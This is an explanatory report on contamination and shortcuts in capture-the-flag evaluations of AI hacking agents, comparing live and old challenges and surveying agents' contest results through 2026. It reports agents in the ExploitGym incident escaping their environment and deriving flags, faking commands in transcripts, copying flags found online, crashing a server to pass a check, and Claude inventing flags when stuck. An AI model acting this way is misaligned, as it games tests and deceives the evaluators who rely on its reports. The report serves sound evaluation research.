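Distributional contamination means the model has seen so many similar puzzles that it can solve a new one by filling in a template. If Bakery shifted letters by seven places rather than three, and the password were "croissant", no writeup would contain the answer. But a model that has read hundreds of writeups about shifted letters would try all 25 possible shifts and pick out the word. People disagree about whether this counts as contamination.

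Acquired contamination covers the lookup described earlier. Angulo and colleagues divide it by whether the agent gets the answer in the test environment, on the open web, or by breaking out of the environment. They argue that freshness does nothing against retrieval from the web, because an agent can find something generated earlier the same day. That is too strong for a live contest, where the agent can't retrieve an answer from the web until a player or organiser posts one. Freshness doesn't help, though, if the organiser has left the flag in a file that the agent can open.

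An agent may even be able to calculate the flag. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke out of their environment and also worked out how the test generated its flags. Angulo and colleagues report that this took only hours and gave the agents a way to produce the flag for any task. The method could be recovered from ExploitGym's published code, so the agents did not need to break out to find it. A contest that generates flags by formula has to guard against this too. Most of the picoCTF 2014 challenges with multiple versions derived each flag from the version number and a secret value. The contest software is public, so the flags were safe only as long as that value stayed secret.

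The five types work well as a checklist but have so far worked less well for grading other people's reports. Two outside reviewers who applied them to 41 published documents often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test. None of the 38 documents left after exclusions addressed all five types.

### Is knowing the template part of the skill?

Expert players rely on templates too, and Lee and colleagues consider looking up techniques and related cases a natural part of solving a challenge. They describe an agent that read a general introduction to CTFs while working on a 2023 CSAW challenge, then inspected the program. The agent found that the program would jump to any address the user typed and contained a function that printed the flag, so it made the program jump to that function. A version of the agent without web search solved the challenge the same way,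 using what the model already knew.

On this view, a contest should reward familiarity with standard attacks. Some teams in CSAW's expert contest built this familiarity into their agents. Xi and colleagues describe a system with a checklist for each challenge category, modelled on the habits of experienced players. The agent had to complete the checklist before trying anything else. A human who worked through such a checklist would not be considered to have cheated.

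The opposing view is that contest puzzles resemble one another more than real systems do. The BYUCTF organiser attributes the agents' success largely to challenges being "written the same way for basically forever" and to how fast AI reads code. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how agents respond to deceptive material planted in challenges, calls CTFs an imperfect model of security work because organisers construct them as puzzles rather than drawing them from systems in use. A player knows that there is a weakness, that it leads to a flag, and usually which category it belongs to, while someone examining a company's network knows none of this. An agent that does well by matching puzzles to templates might therefore do much worse on an unfamiliar system.

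A score on new challenges is good evidence that an agent can apply known kinds of attack to targets it has not seen before, even if it learned those attacks from writeups. This ability is important because automating the exploitation of basic vulnerabilities requires it, and Anthropic's main worry after its contests was that AI would make such automation easier for attackers. But the same score is weak evidence that an agent can discover a new kind of weakness or navigate a system that nobody designed as a puzzle.

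The mix of challenges therefore matters as much as their age. Burket and colleagues contrast picoCTF, where the hard part is mostly carrying out an attack, with advanced contests, where it is often discovering a rare vulnerability or an unexpected combination. Players in one picoCTF challenge were told outright to perform a standard buffer overflow, in which input spills past the memory set aside for it. Solving that challenge shows that an agent can carry out the attack. Solving one with an unfamiliar twist is also evidence that the agent can make such discoveries, provided it did not bypass the twist.

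Angulo and colleagues propose a test for dependence on templates. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that should not affect the skill required, such as new names, different numbers or irrelevant details. The agent then attempts both the standard and the altered versions. If it does worse on the altered versions by more than chance would explain, that would suggest it relies on the familiar form. For Bakery, the tester might rename the functions and add a second, unused password check.

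It is hard to alter a challenge without making it easier or harder. One picoCTF 2014 challenge encrypted a message with a randomly chosen number from 0 to 255. One of its 100 versions got the number 0, which left the message unencrypted, so the teams assigned it could copy out the flag. Burket and colleagues also found that variants are easiest to produce for beginners' challenges. Advanced challenges are difficult partly because they are surprising, and a second version no longer is. Testing with altered challenges therefore works least well for the challenges that would reveal most about an agent's ability to discover new weaknesses.

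### New challenges can have shortcuts too

The flag is supposed to prove that the solver exploited a particular weakness, but players often get it another way. Suppose that Bakery's organiser forgot to replace the real flag with a dummy in the downloadable program. An agent could then list all the readable text in the file and submit the flag without looking at the password check. The argument from dates would still hold, because nothing leaked from the contest and the model has no memory of the challenge, but the flag would be almost no evidence of skill at reverse engineering.

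Some shortcuts take real skill, such as finding a second vulnerability that the organiser overlooked. Capturing the flag this way still demonstrates hacking ability, though perhaps not of the kind or difficulty that the challenge's category and points suggest. Some contests forbid such shortcuts. GCU CSET's *Competition Rules* list exploiting unintended solutions among the grounds for disqualification.

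CAISI found a clear example on its version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks. Agents in this test have to exploit known vulnerabilities in real software. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially constructed request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding, which satisfied the automatic check. Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs for this test, an agent succeeded by crashing the server in this or a similar way. Keeping a task private does not prevent this, because the agent needs no information about the answer. For that reason, Angulo and colleagues do not count it as contamination.

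Shortcuts may well be more common in new challenges than in old ones, which thousands of players have already tried to break. At picoCTF 2014, some challenges came in multiple versions. The organisers solved several versions of each before the contest but missed a fault that made one of these challenges reject some correct flags. They found it about half an hour after the contest began.

A tester also cannot simply sort challenges into sound and faulty ones. Milner and colleagues traced flags on old challenges to their source. At least one of their six models obtained a flag on 196 challenges. On 46% of these, every flag came from a demonstrated attack, and on 13%, none did. The remaining 40% were mixed, so whether a flag reflected an attack depended on the run. There is no reason to expect new challenges to avoid this problem, and a tester can tell which route an agent took only by tracing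 the flag to its source.

### The rules of CSAW's agentic contest

CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) sets out safeguards for a contest in which agents compete without human help. This was not a live contest in the sense used here, because its 50 challenges came from NYU CTF Bench and were at least two years old. The files given to entrants also included the flags. The organisers therefore needed rules to stop agents from using existing answers, which a new challenge prevents because its answers have not yet been published.

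Every model in the competition had to be free of contamination, meaning that nobody had trained it on solutions or flags from the competition's challenges. Any evidence of such training would lead to disqualification. Entrants could study the general patterns of the challenges, tailor their agents to a category and let them retrieve reference material, but could not supply hints or solutions for a particular challenge. People who regard templates as part of the skill draw the line in the same place.

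For each solved challenge, entrants also had to submit the full, unedited trace of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations. They had to submit the agent's code and, if they had trained their own model, the model and its training code.

The ban on contaminated models is nearly impossible to enforce for commercial models, because neither entrants nor organisers can inspect what the companies trained them on. Entrants could use any model, and the organisers offered up to $100 a month in credits for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A strict reading of the ban might have excluded most of the leading models, since so many writeups of these challenges are public. The organisers could at least examine the training code if entrants trained their own model.

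Requiring traces is a stronger safeguard. Xi and colleagues, who include the organisers, describe how they check that a flag follows from the recorded steps, and report eight invalid submissions across CSAW's language-model contests in 2024 and 2025. In one, a script found a factor shared by two encryption keys, used it to break both and confirmed the result, but its last line printed a flag that someone had typed into the script beforehand. Because every earlier step was sound, a reader who skimmed the trace would probably have accepted it. In another submission, a person had told a supposedly autonomous agent which two vulnerabilities to exploit.

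The agentic contest drew only two teams with five members in total, so its rules have had little practical testing. Requiring the same traces would be more effective in a live contest. If a challenge was written after a model was trained, the model can't have silently remembered the solution, which a trace couldn't reveal. The model could still have found an exposed flag or received a hint from a human, but a full trace will often show this.

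Traces are useful only if they are genuine. Angulo and colleagues cite an independent investigation of the ExploitGym incident, which estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it examined contained commands that agents had deliberately faked. The investigators considered the tampering conspicuous and found no subtler cases, but fully successful tampering would leave no evidence in a transcript. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records outside the agent's reach, such as logs of network traffic. Live contests are well suited to this because the organisers' servers can record every connection to a challenge and every flag submitted.

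## The same agents on live and on old challenges

If published solutions inflate scores on old challenges, an agent should do worse on new ones under the same conditions. In the summer of 2025, Lee and colleagues tested this by running six agents in five live contests and on old challenges from NYU CTF Bench. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the old ones. This is probably the most direct comparison so far, but the old challenges may have been easier, so it is unclear how much published solutions contributed to the difference.

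### Six agents on one team

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion, a system to enter agents in contests without disrupting the human players. It works with CTFd, an open-source program for running contests. CTFd ran 38% of the January to August 2025 online contests whose software they could identify.

Registering six agents as six teams would be simplest, but it would push human teams down the scoreboard. It could also lower their scores, because many contests reduce the value of a challenge as more teams solve it. Registering a single team avoids most of this, but as soon as one agent submits the right flag, the contest website marks the challenge as solved for the whole team, and the other five agents can no longer attempt it from scratch.

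CTFusion avoids this problem with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agents and the contest website and keeps a separate record of solved challenges for each agent. Suppose Bakery appears in a live contest and one agent submits flag{fresh_at_five}. The proxy forwards the flag, the website accepts it, and the team gets its points. The other agents still see Bakery as unsolved. If a second agent later submits the same flag, the proxy compares it with the accepted one and credits that agent in the experiment, without contacting the contest website. The public scoreboard therefore shows one team that solved Bakery once.

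The rest of the system keeps conditions equal. A control panel assigns challenges and limits computing power. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated software environment, so it can't interfere with the others. All the agents list challenges and download files through one server built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. That server downloads each file only once, which reduces the load on the contest's computers. A tester can join another CTFd contest by entering its web address and login details, without changing any code.

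Local checking works only if a challenge has one fixed flag, so it would not work if the contest server generated a new flag for every connection. Human teams also still compete against the combined solves of all six agents, because every first solve counts for their shared account. The places that Lee and colleagues report for individual agents must therefore be hypothetical, based on what each agent's own solves would have earned.

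### Scores in five contests and on 180 old challenges

The six agents combined three models with two harnesses. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One harness, EnIGMA, gives a single agent interactive tools such as a debugger. The other, D-CIPHER, divides the work between a planner that sets the strategy and executors that run the commands.

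Lee and colleagues chose five contests that ran on CTFd, allowed software to read the challenges, and covered a range of categories. CubeCTF took place in early July 2025, UIUCTF and WWCTF in late July, and SekaiCTF and scriptCTF in mid-August. Each lasted about two days. According to their developers, the three models' training data ended between April 2024 and early 2025, so none of them can have trained on solutions to these challenges.

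For the comparison, the same agents attempted 180 CSAW challenges from NYU CTF Bench, dating from 2017 to 2023, through the same interface. In both settings an agent had up to three attempts at each challenge and could spend about $3 on each attempt. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, ran out of money or gave up. The scores are therefore pass@3:

| Model | Harness | Live challenges | Old challenges |
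|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.66% (17 of 176) | 19.44% (35 of 180) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.11% (9) | 14.44% (26) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.11% (9) | 12.22% (22) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.11% (9) | 10.56% (19) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.82% (12) | 17.22% (31) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.68% (10) | 12.78% (23) |

The percentages are the published figures, and the counts follow from them, since the live percentages all fit a total of 176 challenges. Some averages in the study's text differ slightly from the table. For example, GPT-4.1's live average is 7.1% in the text, but the table implies 7.4%.

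The best agent, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 17 of the 176 live challenges and 35 of the 180 old ones. If we treat each group as a random sample of all challenges of its kind, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's solve rate is about 6% to 15% on live challenges and about 14% to 26% on old ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two solve rates only about one time in a hundred.

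All six agents did worse on the live challenges, but their results are not independent evidence because they all attempted the same two sets. If the live set happened to be harder, all six would score lower on it. The agents also entered each contest only once, and Lee and colleagues warn that they could not repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals for their averages.

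No single contest accounts for the gap. SekaiCTF, with 37 challenges, was the hardest for the agents. GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA would have come 651st of the 1,054 teams that scored. The other five agents did not place, which suggests they solved nothing. Without SekaiCTF, the live average would still be only between 7% and 8%.

The agents were weak and had a tight budget of $3 per attempt. On the old challenges, only 5.2% of their 3,024 attempts succeeded. In 43% of attempts, the agent used up its budget. In another 29% it stalled, for instance because it had opened a text editor and never exited, or was waiting for output that never came. In the remaining 23% it gave up. A challenge that takes more steps is more likely to exhaust the budget, so even a modest difference in difficulty could have a large effect on these scores.

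### Searching the web and ignoring prior knowledge

Lee and colleagues ran two more experiments on the old challenges to see how much published solutions could matter. The first was the web search test, in which D-CIPHER's score across the three models rose from 12.59% (68 of 540 possible solves) to 24.07% (130 of 540).

A review of the logs found 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it solved the challenge using a writeup it had retrieved. These cases could account for all 62 extra solves, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges without cheating. For a challenge called 1nsayne, the agent opened the documentation of NYU CTF Bench, installed the software package that distributes the suite, and loaded the challenge's record, which included the flag.

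The instructions partly encouraged the agent to look up solutions. They required it to begin with a web search, and the example plan for binary exploitation started with research into "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. The experiment shows that lookup can roughly double a score on an old suite, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would look up solutions without such encouragement.

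It also provides little evidence about the gap between old and live challenges. Neither harness had a search tool in the main experiment, so looking up solutions probably contributed little to the 14.4%. If published solutions raised that figure, it must have been mostly because the models remembered them from training.

In the second experiment, to limit recall, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to use no pre-trained knowledge of the assignment and to "rely only on your own reasoning". They changed nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available, so they tested only the other two models. GPT-4.1's solves fell from 26 to 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 23 to 18. Their combined total fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%).

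This fall is probably real, but the published totals can't establish it. If the runs with and without the instruction were two independent samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. But both sets of runs used the same challenges, so a paired test, which counts only the challenges whose outcome changed, would be more sensitive. That test needs the results for individual challenges, which Lee and colleagues do not publish. If about 20 or more of the 35 solves repeated solves from the original runs, the fall would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That much repetition is likely, because an agent tends to solve the same easy challenges each time.

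The cause of the fall is less clear, because the instruction may also have suppressed legitimate knowledge, such as how a standard encryption scheme works. Lee and colleagues intended the model to keep using general security knowledge, but the wording does not clearly say so. On the other hand, a model can't forget a writeup on request, so recall may have continued to help despite the instruction. Adding the same instruction in a live contest would help separate these effects. The models would have no solutions to remember there, so any fall would have to come from suppressing legitimate knowledge or from a general reluctance to try things.

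The experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gap recall might explain. The same two agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with D-CIPHER, solved 19 of 352 live challenges, or 5.4%. This was 8.2 percentage points below their solve rate on old challenges, which the instruction lowered by 3.9 points. Even if that whole fall came from suppressing recall, slightly more than half of the gap would remain. The rest could come from recall that the instruction failed to suppress, or from the live challenges being harder.

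More recent evidence suggests that the models didn't simply remember the flags. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran nine newer models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse engineering challenges from picoCTF and NYU CTF Bench, also using D-CIPHER. To test for memorised flags, it gave each model only a challenge's description, without tools or files, and asked for the flag. The models reproduced some of the picoCTF flags but showed very little recall of those from NYU CTF Bench. *Reveree* also ran the agents again on renamed or reworded challenges, and they still solved most of the ones they had solved before.

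Newer models have had more opportunity to train on writeups of these challenges, so it would be surprising if GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries had remembered many more flags. But the test covered only reverse engineering, which makes up 47 of the 180 old challenges in the comparison. It also does not rule out that models remembered methods. A model that remembered Bakery's three-letter shift from a writeup could still use it even if Bakery were renamed.

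### CTFtime's weights

Lee and colleagues argue that the two sets of challenges are broadly comparable in difficulty, based on the weight that CTFtime assigns to each event. The five live contests have an average weight of 39.64, and the CSAW rounds that the old challenges come from average 31.64. By this measure the live contests were somewhat harder, though the ranges overlap. Lee and colleagues call the weight a coarse proxy, but it is even coarser than their comparison suggests.

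CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?* explains that the weight is part of the formula for ranking teams over a season. It determines how much an event counts. The rating points on the site fit this formula:

rating points = weight × (team's score ÷ winner's score + 1 ÷ team's place)

CubeCTF had a weight of 24.71, so its winner received 24.71 × (1 + 1) = 49.42 rating points. The runner-up scored 4,986 to the winner's 5,484 and received 24.71 × (0.909 + 0.5) = 34.82, which matches the results on CTFtime.

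Teams usually set the weight by vote. Any team that scored in the event or was in the previous year's top 50 can vote, as long as it has taken part in at least two events. The organisers and the winning team can't vote. For a new event, or one whose weight is below 25, the vote can't set a weight above 25. For other Jeopardy-style contests, the limit is one and a half times the previous year's weight.

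Because of the ceiling, new contests of very different difficulty can get the same weight. The organisers of scriptCTF describe its challenges on CTFtime as "mostly beginner friendly", and many of the players who voted agreed, but the votes on CTFtime still gave it 24.69 out of a possible 25. CubeCTF, also held for the first time in 2025, advertised "medium-hard" challenges and has practically the same weight. WWCTF, at 24.48, is also close to the ceiling. These three contests supplied 108 of the 176 live challenges, so the weight is a very poor measure of difficulty for most of the live set.

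A contest that players rate above the ceiling can take years to reach the weight they think it deserves. CTFtime lists SekaiCTF at 24.86 in 2022 and 2023, 36.96 in 2024 and 55 in 2025. Each of the last two figures is just under one and a half times the one before, although the stated rule would have held the 2024 figure to 25. The 55 is also out of date because CTFtime normally uses the weight from the previous year's vote. CTFtime shows that players who voted on the 2025 event gave it 79.25 out of a possible 82.5. For UIUCTF, by contrast, Lee and colleagues used 69.35, which CTFtime lists as the result of the 2025 event's vote. Their average therefore mixes votes on 2025 events with votes from the year before.

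The votes reflect more than difficulty. One SekaiCTF voter gave the maximum and mentioned only the look of the website, while another gave 30 because of a challenge that nobody had proved solvable. Some UIUCTF voters gave the event 1 out of 100 to offset other people's votes of 100, though they said it deserved about 50.

Organisers' own descriptions on CTFtime often disagree with the weights:

| Event | How its organisers describe it | Weight |
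|---|---|---|
| DawgCTF 2025 | Introductory | 69.00 |
| CSAW qualifying round 2020 | Entry-level | 59.00 |
| SekaiCTF 2025 | For intermediate and advanced players | 55.00 |
| CubeCTF 2025 | Medium-hard | 24.71 |
| scriptCTF 2025 | Mostly beginner-friendly | 24.70 |
| CSAW final round 2020 | Harder than the qualifying round | 24.40 |
| CSAW qualifying round 2025 | Entry-level | 16.47 |

A contest's weight on CTFtime does not measure its difficulty. CTFtime gives one introductory contest a weight of 69, which is higher than that of SekaiCTF, a harder contest. The weight of the CSAW qualifying round fell sharply between 2020 and 2025, though its organisers still call it entry-level on CTFtime.

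The two CSAW rounds provide the best test, because the agents attempted challenges from both. The finals are described on CTFtime as harder than the qualifying rounds, and the agents succeeded less often on them. Lee and colleagues report 42 successes in 1,233 attempts on challenges from the finals, or 3.4%, and 116 in 1,791 on challenges from the qualifying rounds, or 6.5%. The weights, however, suggest that the finals were slightly easier. From 2017 to 2021, the years in which both rounds have a weight, the average was 31.4 for the finals and 35.5 for the qualifying rounds.

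The success rate per attempt was therefore almost twice as high on the qualifying rounds as on the finals, although both are old and have public solutions. Some of this difference could also come from agents recalling solutions, since more teams play the qualifying rounds and probably publish more writeups about them. Still, the gap between two rounds of the same contest is nearly as large as the factor of 2.3 between old and live challenges. A difference in difficulty that CTFtime's weights don't reflect could produce most of the live-to-old gap.

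### Other differences between the two sets

A different mix of categories is a less likely explanation. On the old challenges, the agents averaged 26.7% in the miscellaneous category, 18.4% in reverse engineering, 10.3% in cryptography and 4.8% in forensics. Only the forensics score is below their overall average of 6.3% on the live challenges. If the agents had performed equally well within each category in both settings, nearly three quarters of the live challenges would have had to be forensics to bring the average down to 6.3%.

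The old set had also been checked more thoroughly. Shao and colleagues kept only challenges that they had confirmed to work, and Lee and colleagues removed others that they could not repair. Live contests are used as the organisers wrote them, including any mistakes, and a challenge that no one can solve counts as a failure for every agent. They also contain kinds of puzzle that test suites tend to leave out. Several scriptCTF players praised its research challenges, including some that involved working out where a photograph was taken. One broken challenge in 176 makes little difference to an average score, but a dozen challenges that a text-based agent can hardly attempt would lower it noticeably.

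Lee and colleagues say in their limitations that they can't separate contamination from difficulty, and they describe their results as indicative. In their conclusion, they state more definitely that old test suites inflate success rates. The data support the more cautious claim. These agents scored substantially lower on these live challenges, but while recall may explain part of the difference, harder challenges could explain most of it.

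Comparing live and old challenges from one contest series would be more informative. The same agents could attempt a new CSAW qualifying round while it is in progress and then those from earlier years. The 2025 round took place in mid-September, four weeks after the last contest in the experiment. CSAW's organisers write every qualifying round for the same kind of player, so difficulty would vary less than it does between CSAW and SekaiCTF. Difficulty can still change over the years, especially if organisers make their challenges harder in response to AI. Testers could partly correct for this by comparing challenges that similar shares of human teams had solved.

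### Does the ranking of the models hold?

Old challenges could still be useful for ranking models even if they exaggerate every score. Lee and colleagues suggest they are, because GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third on both live and old challenges.

The live scores are too close to support this. Across both harnesses, the three models solved 26, 22 and 18 of 352 live challenges. If the first and last models were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Three models can finish in only six orders, so a random live ranking would match the old one a sixth of the time.

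GPT-4.1 led the live contests only when it ran with EnIGMA. With D-CIPHER it solved nine live challenges, one fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same number as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That agent came third of the six on the old challenges but tied for last in the live contests. The study's claim that EnIGMA did better than D-CIPHER with every model does not hold for the live contests either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nine challenges with each harness.

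Results from individual contests vary even more. At CubeCTF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER did best of the six and would have placed 90th of 375 scoring teams, while GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA would have placed 163rd. Three weeks later at UIUCTF, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA did best and would have placed 335th of 642, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER would have placed 535th. CubeCTF had 16 challenges and UIUCTF had 31, so one or two solves can reverse the order. The live results are compatible with a stable ranking, but they would look much the same if the three models were equally good.

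### The gap for current models

The three models were far from the strongest available even in August 2025, and they are now several generations old. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that players widely noticed a sudden improvement in AI performance at contests around January and February 2026. The 6.3% average is therefore no evidence of what today's agents can do in a live contest.

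The factor of 2.3 between old and live scores doesn't apply to newer models either. They have trained on more recent web pages, so they have had more chances to learn published solutions, which would widen the gap. But they are also better at finding weaknesses themselves, so fewer of their successes would depend on a remembered solution, which would narrow it. At least one later agent did better on new challenges than was predicted from its calibration.

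The gap may also have moved to harder challenges. Macaulay and colleagues, who run a university's competition programme, observe that agents solve the standard kinds of web challenge more and more reliably. In their experience, agents struggle with the hardest ones because no one has written up anything similar, and they do better once a writeup appears. If so, an average over a whole contest would hide most of the remaining gap, which would be large on the hardest challenges and absent on easy ones. They base this on their own play, observation of contests and three interviews, and did not run the same agent on matched old and new challenges.

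As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between live and old challenges using models from this year, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown. Measuring it would require running the same agent in a live contest and on older challenges of similar difficulty, with the same harness and budget and without access to published solutions.

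## What AI agents have solved in live contests since 2025

The agents that Lee and colleagues entered in the summer of 2025 were weak and ran on small budgets. AI companies, research groups and hobbyists have been entering stronger ones since the spring of that year. In March 2025, agents solved most of the challenges in some easier contests, and by the spring of 2026, teams that ran agents were solving every challenge in some contests. Agents have done worse at the hardest contests. Claude solved nothing at two of them in April 2025, and a year later agents still could not solve most of the challenges at such events on their own.

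The number of challenges solved is a better measure of an agent's skill than its place on the leaderboard, which also depends on who else entered and how long they kept playing. At the Airbnb contest in June 2025, an invitation-only event for technology companies, Claude was fourth after an hour with 13 challenges solved, but finished 39th with 15. Claude's place in the top 3% at picoCTF is less impressive than it sounds because 3,927 of the 10,460 registered teams never solved a challenge.

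### Claude's seven contests of 2025

Anthropic entered its first Jeopardy-style contest on a whim. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Keane Lucas, a member of the company's in-house hacking team, was at a hotel, noticed that picoCTF had started and wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges. By the end of June, Anthropic had entered Claude in seven contests:

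| Contest | Dates in 2025 | Kind of contest | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate defence contest, qualifier | 8 February | Network defence, 8 hours | 10th of 28 teams |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March | Fixed challenges, for school pupils | 32 of 41 solved |
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March | Fixed challenges, open to AI and human teams | 19 of 20 solved |
| Western collegiate defence contest, regional final | 28 March | Network defence, 16 hours | 6th of 9 teams |
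| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Fixed challenges, for experts | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | Fixed challenges, for experts | None solved |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | Fixed challenges, for technology companies | 15 of 30 solved |

The amount of human help varied, even within a contest. For part of picoCTF, a researcher typed the challenges into the ordinary Claude chat website and talked them through with the model. At other times Claude had its own computer with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and its score rose much faster. The 32 solves include work from both set-ups. At AI vs. Humans, a researcher started Claude late, and it read the challenge files and submitted flags by itself while the researcher was moving house.

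The two zeros are hard to interpret because a model that nearly solved three challenges would score the same as one that understood none. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so the result places Claude below the roughly 30% that solved something but doesn't show how far below. According to the abstract of Lucas's DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF when it was stuck.

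Like Claude at Airbnb, other agents in 2025 solved some challenges quickly, but extra time helped them little with the rest.

In the two defence contests, teams keep a network running while the organisers attack it, so there is no count of solved challenges. Claude had an easier job than the students because the attackers targeted it less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the final it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

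### AI vs. Humans

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the AI vs. Humans contest with Hack The Box. The 20 challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, and players could solve all of them without contacting a server. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists seven agents, which worked without human help once the contest began. Four solved 19 challenges, one solved 18 and two solved 14.

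Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) gives a different count, with five of eight AI teams solving 19 challenges. This count is probably right, judging by Anthropic's account, which also counts eight AI teams and places Claude fourth among them and 30th overall. In Petrov and Volkov's list, a team from a frontier AI laboratory, FCT, has the same score and overall place, so it is almost certainly Anthropic's entry. The list shows only two AI teams ahead of FCT, so the eighth team, which is missing from the list, must also have finished ahead of it, and would have needed at least 19 solves to do so. Anthropic's 19 out of 20 is one of the five results, not a separate success.

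The event barely separated the AI agents by skill, because so many of them solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The developers of the agent CAI had spent about 500 hours on their harness, and a solo entrant had spent 17. Palisade used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, off the shelf with a prompt. All three solved 19. No AI team solved the remaining challenge. About 14% of the participating human teams solved it, and 19 human teams solved all 20.

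### An agent that beat its forecast

Palisade also entered React and Plan, the agent design that Turtayev and colleagues had used on InterCode-CTF. Before the contest, Petrov and Volkov ran it on older Hack The Box-style tasks and used the results to set the difficulty, aiming for it to solve about half the challenges. In the contest, it solved 14 of the 20.

The forecast was based on old tasks, but the agent was scored on new ones. If published solutions had inflated its results on the old tasks, it should have solved fewer than half of the new ones. Lee and colleagues found that scores were 2.3 times as high on old challenges as on live ones. A drop of that size would have cut the agent's expected success rate from 50% to about 22%, and at that rate its chance of solving 14 or more of 20 challenges is less than one in 100,000. Chance could explain the four solves beyond the expected ten,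 since an agent with a 50% chance on each challenge would solve at least 14 about 6% of the time.

If the new challenges were easier than Palisade intended, that could have hidden some drop in score from the lack of published solutions. The other agents' high scores fit that possibility, but they also fit Petrov and Volkov's explanation that outside teams had built better agents than Palisade expected. The result therefore doesn't rule out that recall helped on the older tasks, though it does show that an agent can move from old challenges to new ones without its score falling.

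### The same agents a week later

On 21 March 2025, Palisade entered several of the agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges in a much wider range of categories. CAI solved 20, Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five, an agent built on the programming tool Aider solved three, and React and Plan solved two.

CAI's developers at the company Alias Robotics report that it captured 30 of 77 flags, or 39% (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). Petrov and Volkov count the same result as 32% of the challenges. The percentages differ because some challenges had more than one flag. Both are probably lower than they could have been, because the company stopped the agent after three hours.

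Palisade's harnesses could not properly handle outside servers, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Of the roughly 21 challenges that did not require them, the Claude Code agent solved at most a quarter, after solving 95% of the previous week's challenges. React and Plan solved at most a tenth, down from 70%. Models do not get worse in a week, so the drop came from the challenges, and it is larger than most of the differences between models that people use such contests to measure.

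### GPT-5 in harder contests

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 was tried later in 2025 in two contests with high weights on CTFtime, the ASIS qualifier and CorCTF, after a test run at snakeCTF, which has a much lower weight. A person either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so GPT-5 was not autonomous in the way the AI vs. Humans entries were. When a solution from ChatGPT failed, the person pasted back the error message and the model corrected its answer.

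GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three contests and finished in roughly the top tenth of the scoring teams each time. Reworr and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI now outperforms 93% of human experts in elite contests. But GPT-5 averaged just over three solves per contest, so most of the teams it beat must have solved only a few challenges. Anyone may enter, so the scoring teams were not necessarily experts.

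The challenges themselves are better evidence of skill. In Empties, a challenge from ASIS, players received 19 signed messages and the program that had signed them, and had to recover the secret key. The program combined the key with each message and then scrambled the result with random noise. This noise flipped each bit only about 42% of the time, instead of the 50% needed to reveal nothing. GPT-5 found a sum that combines 760 noisy readings of each bit of the key. About 319 of the readings should be ones if the true bit is 0, and about 441 if it is 1. Chance typically moves these totals by only about 14, so the two cases are easy to tell apart and the whole key can be recovered.

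Of the 368 scoring teams, 32 solved Empties. GPT-5 solved it in 35 minutes, while the median human team submitted the flag almost six hours after the challenge appeared. That time includes sleep and work on other challenges, though, and the fastest team took 25 minutes.

### One set of challenges, twelve agents

A contest at the university William & Mary allows a much cleaner comparison, because Tang and colleagues ran 12 agents on the same 17 new challenges while human teams were competing on them. They combined four harnesses with three of Anthropic's models and allowed up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time. The agents worked without human help. They solved these numbers of challenges:

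| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best of them earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96 in model fees. It solved 71% of the challenges but earned only 64% of the points because it did worse on the challenges worth the most.

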